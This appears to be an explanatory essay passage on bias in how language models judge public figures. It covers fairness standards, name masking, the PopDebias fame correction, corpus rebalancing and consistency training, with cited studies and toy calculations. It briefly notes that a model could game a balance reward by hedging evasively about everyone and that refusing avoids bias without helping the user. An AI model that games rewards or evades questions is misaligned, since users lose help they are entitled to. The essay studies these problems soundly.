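Equal treatment is the easiest standard to test because researchers don't need to know the right score. They find two people with similar records and check whether the model judges them alike. In *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026) note that someone who hates cats isn't necessarily biased against them, since that person may dislike all animals equally. But by the same reasoning, a model that praised every dictator equally would pass. Someone also has to choose a counterpart for Hale. Phan and colleagues pair Barack Obama with Ronald Reagan, and pairing him with Richard Nixon could make the same answers look far more lopsided. Equal treatment works best for the chemist because many chemists have similar records, so a model that prefers the ones with busy press offices would fail.

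Researchers can compare a model's judgments with opinion polls, but people living under a dictator may be afraid to tell a pollster the truth. Averaging the country's two opposing views of Hale gives a lukewarm opinion that hardly anyone holds. Nobody has polled the public about the chemist. People also get their opinions partly from the newspapers and websites in the training data, so a model could match the polls perfectly and still repeat the slant of the coverage.

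Experts are a better guide to the dictator, at least once historians can read the regime's files. They are less help with Hale, because political scientists have party loyalties too. The few people qualified to assess the chemist are probably collaborators or rivals. Citation counts are an imperfect substitute for expert judgment because they partly measure visibility. In *Whose Name Comes Up?*, Barolo, Valentin and colleagues (2025) found that models asked to recommend scholars favor productive, highly cited ones, a preference that would count as accuracy if citations were the standard.

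The documented record is the strongest of the four for factual matters. Investigators can check whether the dictator ordered the killings, how often Hale missed votes, and whether other laboratories reproduced the chemist's results. But the record has gaps, some of them because powerful people destroy papers. It also doesn't determine how much each fact should count. Hale's admirers and critics may agree about which tax cuts Hale voted for and still disagree about whether those votes served the country.

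A sensible approach is to check a model's facts against the record, and to check how it weighs them by testing whether it applies the same standard to everyone. If missed votes count heavily against Hale, they should count just as heavily against a senator from the other party with the same attendance. Some disagreement about values will remain, and a model can describe it rather than hide it in a single score.

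### Why equal sentiment is not neutrality

In the name-swapping study, equal scores for all politicians were the right target because every name appeared in the same sentences. But real people's conduct differs, so a model asked about the people themselves could give the dictator and the chemist the same score only by inventing virtues for one, inventing faults for the other, or refusing to discuss what they did. Ceron and colleagues reject equal balance as a goal for similar reasons, warning that it could mean giving defenses of Nazism the same opportunity as other opinions.

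Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025), in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, argue that a moderate view isn't neutral, because it is also a political position, and that declining to take a side favors whichever side is stronger. They recommend approximations to neutrality, each with a drawback. A refusal avoids a biased answer but doesn't help the user. Presenting several viewpoints can make the response long and make a weak argument look as credible as a strong one.

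*Embracing Contradiction* (2025) recounts the philosopher John Rawls's argument that neutrality of procedure, aim and effect cannot all hold at once. Rawls thought neutrality of effect was impossible. A model that held every official to the same standard of honesty would follow a neutral procedure, but its answers would hurt corrupt officials more than honest ones.

### Hiding the name

When a model has to judge a text, the simplest remedy is to hide who the text is about. Elbouanani and colleagues did this by replacing real politicians with invented ones. According to *Analyzing and reducing political bias in large language models*, a summary by the researchers' institute, CEA-List, this halved the political bias without hurting performance. In most cases, accuracy rose slightly. A placeholder such as "Person A" would also hide the sex and probable origin that the invented names revealed.

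Hiding a person's name removes context. A reader may need to know who "finally kept a promise" to tell whether the phrase is praise or sarcasm. A newsroom measuring the tone of its own coverage may find that loss acceptable.

Hiding the name can't help with a question such as "Is Hale trustworthy?", but a user could instead ask about a summary of Hale's record with the name removed. This should work much better for the soil chemist than for a famous person, whose record is often as recognizable as the name. For example, a model can identify the German leader who invaded Poland in 1939 without seeing the name "Hitler."

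### Dividing out fame

PopDebias, the correction that Abdallah and colleagues propose, is for questions in which a model chooses among several names. It treats the probability of each answer as a product:

probability of an answer ∝ popularity prior × popularity-free belief

The prior is the model's tendency to choose a famous name whatever the question is. Dividing by it leaves the model's belief about this question.

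Suppose we ask a model which of two economists, the famous Moss or the obscure Keller, first proposed a certain tax, and it gives Moss a 60% probability and Keller 40%. If fame alone makes the model twice as likely to choose Moss, we can correct for this by halving Moss's figure to 30%. Rescaling the two figures to add up to 100% gives Moss 43% and Keller 57%, so the answer changes to Keller. If Moss did propose the tax, the correction has made a right answer wrong.

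In practice, PopDebias doesn't measure the prior in the training corpus. It multiplies each probability by a weight based on Wikipedia page views:

weight = 1 − b × (option's popularity / highest popularity among the options)

The strength of the correction, b, varies by question, depending on factors such as the model's confidence and the fame of its first choice. If b is 0.5 and Keller is a fifth as popular as Moss, the weights are 0.5 for Moss and 0.9 for Keller, and the probabilities become 45% and 55%. A last step moves both probabilities toward an even split, which lowers the model's confidence without changing which person ranks first.

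The table shows average accuracy for 22 models on four sets of factual questions.

| Version of the questions | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Random wrong options | 42.5% | 49.6% |
| All wrong options more famous than the right answer | 43.8% | 75.8% |
| All wrong options less famous than the right answer | 43.3% | 45.8% |
| "None of the above" is right | 14.5% | 25.9% |

The 32-point gain in the second row greatly overstates the benefit. The right answer there is always the least famous option, so a program that ignored the question and chose the most obscure name would score 100%. The gain of about 7 points with random options is more realistic, though many of those questions also had obscure right answers.

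The third row is meant to cover questions whose right answer is the most famous option. PopDebias always gives that option the lowest weight, so it can't help a model choose it. The small gain probably comes from questions for which the researchers couldn't find enough less famous wrong answers and used random ones instead. The harm to accuracy when fame is real evidence therefore remains unclear. For example, public attention is a relevant clue to which of two physicists had more influence on the field, and PopDebias would discount it.

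PopDebias also needs the probability the model gives each option, which most commercial developers don't release. To calibrate b, it needs a set of questions with known answers, which by default is a tenth of the data. There is no answer key for which senator is more honest, so the developer would first have to adopt one of the four standards. The method doesn't correct for hostile coverage, either. If such coverage had already made the model too unlikely to choose a famous senator as the more honest of two, dividing out fame would make the error worse.

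### Changing the corpus

Developers can also change what the model learns from, for example by reweighting sources. Suppose Hale has 1,000 mentions, of which 400 come from a hostile site and average −0.8, while the other 600 average zero. The average across all mentions is −0.32. If the developer uses only half of the hostile site's pages, the average rises to −0.20, but the model also learns half as much from that site about everyone else.

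Removing repeated text can have a larger effect on people with little coverage. For example, a county official might have 40 ordinary articles averaging +0.1 and one hostile wire story, scored −0.8, that 60 websites reprinted. The average is −0.44 if every copy is counted and +0.08 if only one is. Dropping the copies is an improvement if the story was a trivial insult. If it reported a conviction for fraud, 60 editors had a good reason to print it, and a single copy may give the conviction too little weight.

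The chemist needs more text. With ten mentions averaging +0.4, and the toy model's usual default of +0.1 with a weight of 100, the chemist scores +0.13. Adding 190 equally favorable mentions, perhaps from scientific journals or newspapers in another language, raises the score to +0.30. But the easiest new text to find may be press releases from the chemist's employer.

Whoever rebalances a corpus also gains power over reputations. *Position* (2026), a paper on how alignment methods could serve censorship, warns that data filters can suppress particular facts and viewpoints. Filtering a public dataset can also affect models trained on it by other developers, who may not know it was filtered.

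There is little evidence that rebalancing training data improves models' judgments of people. The closest test is the Alpaca experiment by Yan and colleagues, in which adding ordinary examples about Joe Biden to hostile ones made the model's answers less negative. But that experiment used fine-tuning data, and the benefit of a corrected pretraining corpus might fade during later training, as most of the planted preferences did in Graf and colleagues' larger models.

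*Recursive Training Loops in LLMs* (2025) divided senators' tweets into left-leaning and right-leaning sets and trained models on each. Over successive generations, the models' tweets became more neutral, and the leaning of the original tweets affected the direction and size of the shift. A model that drifts toward neutral text may look less biased without being better informed.

Ordinary filtering seems unlikely to remove a political tilt by accident. Ceron and colleagues found the same broad political direction in lightly and heavily curated corpora, although the strength of the stances differed on foreign and economic policy. They leave the effect of deliberately modifying the data to future work.

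### Training for equal treatment

Post-training can impose one of the standards more directly. Phan and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B, an open model, with about 500 prompts aimed at balance and another 500 aimed at helpfulness. For each topic in the balance set, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote one left-leaning and one right-leaning answer. Gemini then placed Qwen's answer on a five-point scale between the two, and answers at the midpoint earned the most reward.

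A model could easily earn the reward for balance by hedging about everyone, so the researchers multiplied it by a reward for helpfulness. A perfectly balanced but evasive answer then earned little. They tested the model on matched requests to praise or criticize opposing subjects, with GPT-5.5 as the judge.

| Model | Balance between paired answers | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B before training | 20.9% | 51.6% |
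| Qwen3-14B after training | 61.5% | 95.1% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 47.4% | 87.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40.5% | 72.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 38.0% | 76.3% |

The training and the test used the same list of manipulative techniques, which probably raised the trained model's test score. But its score also rose, from 82% to 98%, on a separate benchmark of whether models help both political sides equally. Instructions alone helped less than training. When the researchers gave Claude models Anthropic's published instructions on even-handedness, the models became more balanced but less helpful, by about the same amount.

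The training also made the model value different public figures' lives more equally. Equality is a defensible target here, but these values, like those in Mazeika and colleagues' test of GPT-4o, are not judgments of anyone's honesty or ability.

As a side effect, the model's own policy preferences became more centrist. Phan and colleagues caution that the midpoint on an issue isn't necessarily the consensus, and that any slant in the two reference answers becomes part of what the model learns to treat as balanced. For the dictator, the midpoint between an admirer's essay and a critic's would be a bad target even if both essays were well written.

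### What users can do

Users can't retrain an assistant, but they can ask it for criteria and evidence before it gives a judgment. This should make it harder for the model to pick a favorite and then justify the choice. No study described here has measured how this affects judgments of public figures, though two have tested related instructions.

In *Authority Bias in Conversational Search Engines for Academic Paper Recommendation*, Jinadu, Ghazvinian and colleagues (2026) gave eight models 250 research questions, each with ten computer science papers to choose from. They then swapped the author names, journals or conferences, and citation counts between prestigious and less prestigious papers, leaving titles and abstracts unchanged. The table shows how often the recommendation changed and how often the models' explanations mentioned prestige.

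| Instruction | Explanations mentioning prestige | Recommendations that changed |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the paper that best answers the question | 31.6% | 44.2% |
| Do not consider fame or citation counts | 13.4% | 41.9% |
| Judge only by the abstract | 7.6% | 31.4% |

The strictest instruction helped in all eight models. It reduced mentions of prestige by about three quarters, but changes of recommendation by less than a third. A response may therefore list evidence about Hale even though that evidence didn't determine the verdict. The milder instruction may have backfired in the three most advanced models, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Their recommendations changed more often under it, by 2 to 5 points, but the increase is statistically significant only when the three are combined.

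Prestige may not explain all of the changes. The models ran at their default settings, which normally include some randomness, so a few recommendations might have changed even with identical input. Only 41% of the changes after the exchange were toward a paper with higher apparent prestige.

Abdallah and colleagues warned four models that popular options might be wrong, and separately told them to think step by step. On the questions with more famous wrong options, the effects ranged from a loss of about 4 points to a gain of about 4. This is a weak test of reasoning because the prompt ended with "Answer:" and the researchers scored the very next token, so the models apparently had no room to write out any reasoning.

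Users who want a list of people can ask for a different mix of names. Espín-Noboa and Méndez's *Whose Name Comes Up?* (2026), a sequel to the study by Barolo and colleagues, tested this by asking 22 models for the top 100 physicists. Requests for a gender-balanced list produced more diverse names, but fewer of those names matched a real author in the American Physical Society's records. Some of the unmatched names may belong to real physicists who never published in the society's journals. In a separate test of two Gemini models, web search kept the share of matched names high but generally made the lists less diverse.

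Whether a list is fair depends on the standard. Espín-Noboa and Méndez score diversity by how evenly a list is divided between groups, and parity by how closely its makeup matches the field's. If 15% of physicists were women, no list could get a perfect score of 1 on both measures. A list that was half women would score 1 for diversity and 0.65 for parity, while a list that was 15% women would score 0.61 for diversity and 1 for parity.

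To get a judgment of Hale, a user could first ask what makes a senator effective, without naming anyone, and settle on a few criteria. The user could then ask for dated evidence on each criterion, with links, and open the links. Next, the user can ask the same questions about a senator from the other party in a new conversation. If the model treats missed votes as a serious failing for one senator and a minor detail for the other, it has treated them unequally, even if each answer looks reasonable by itself.
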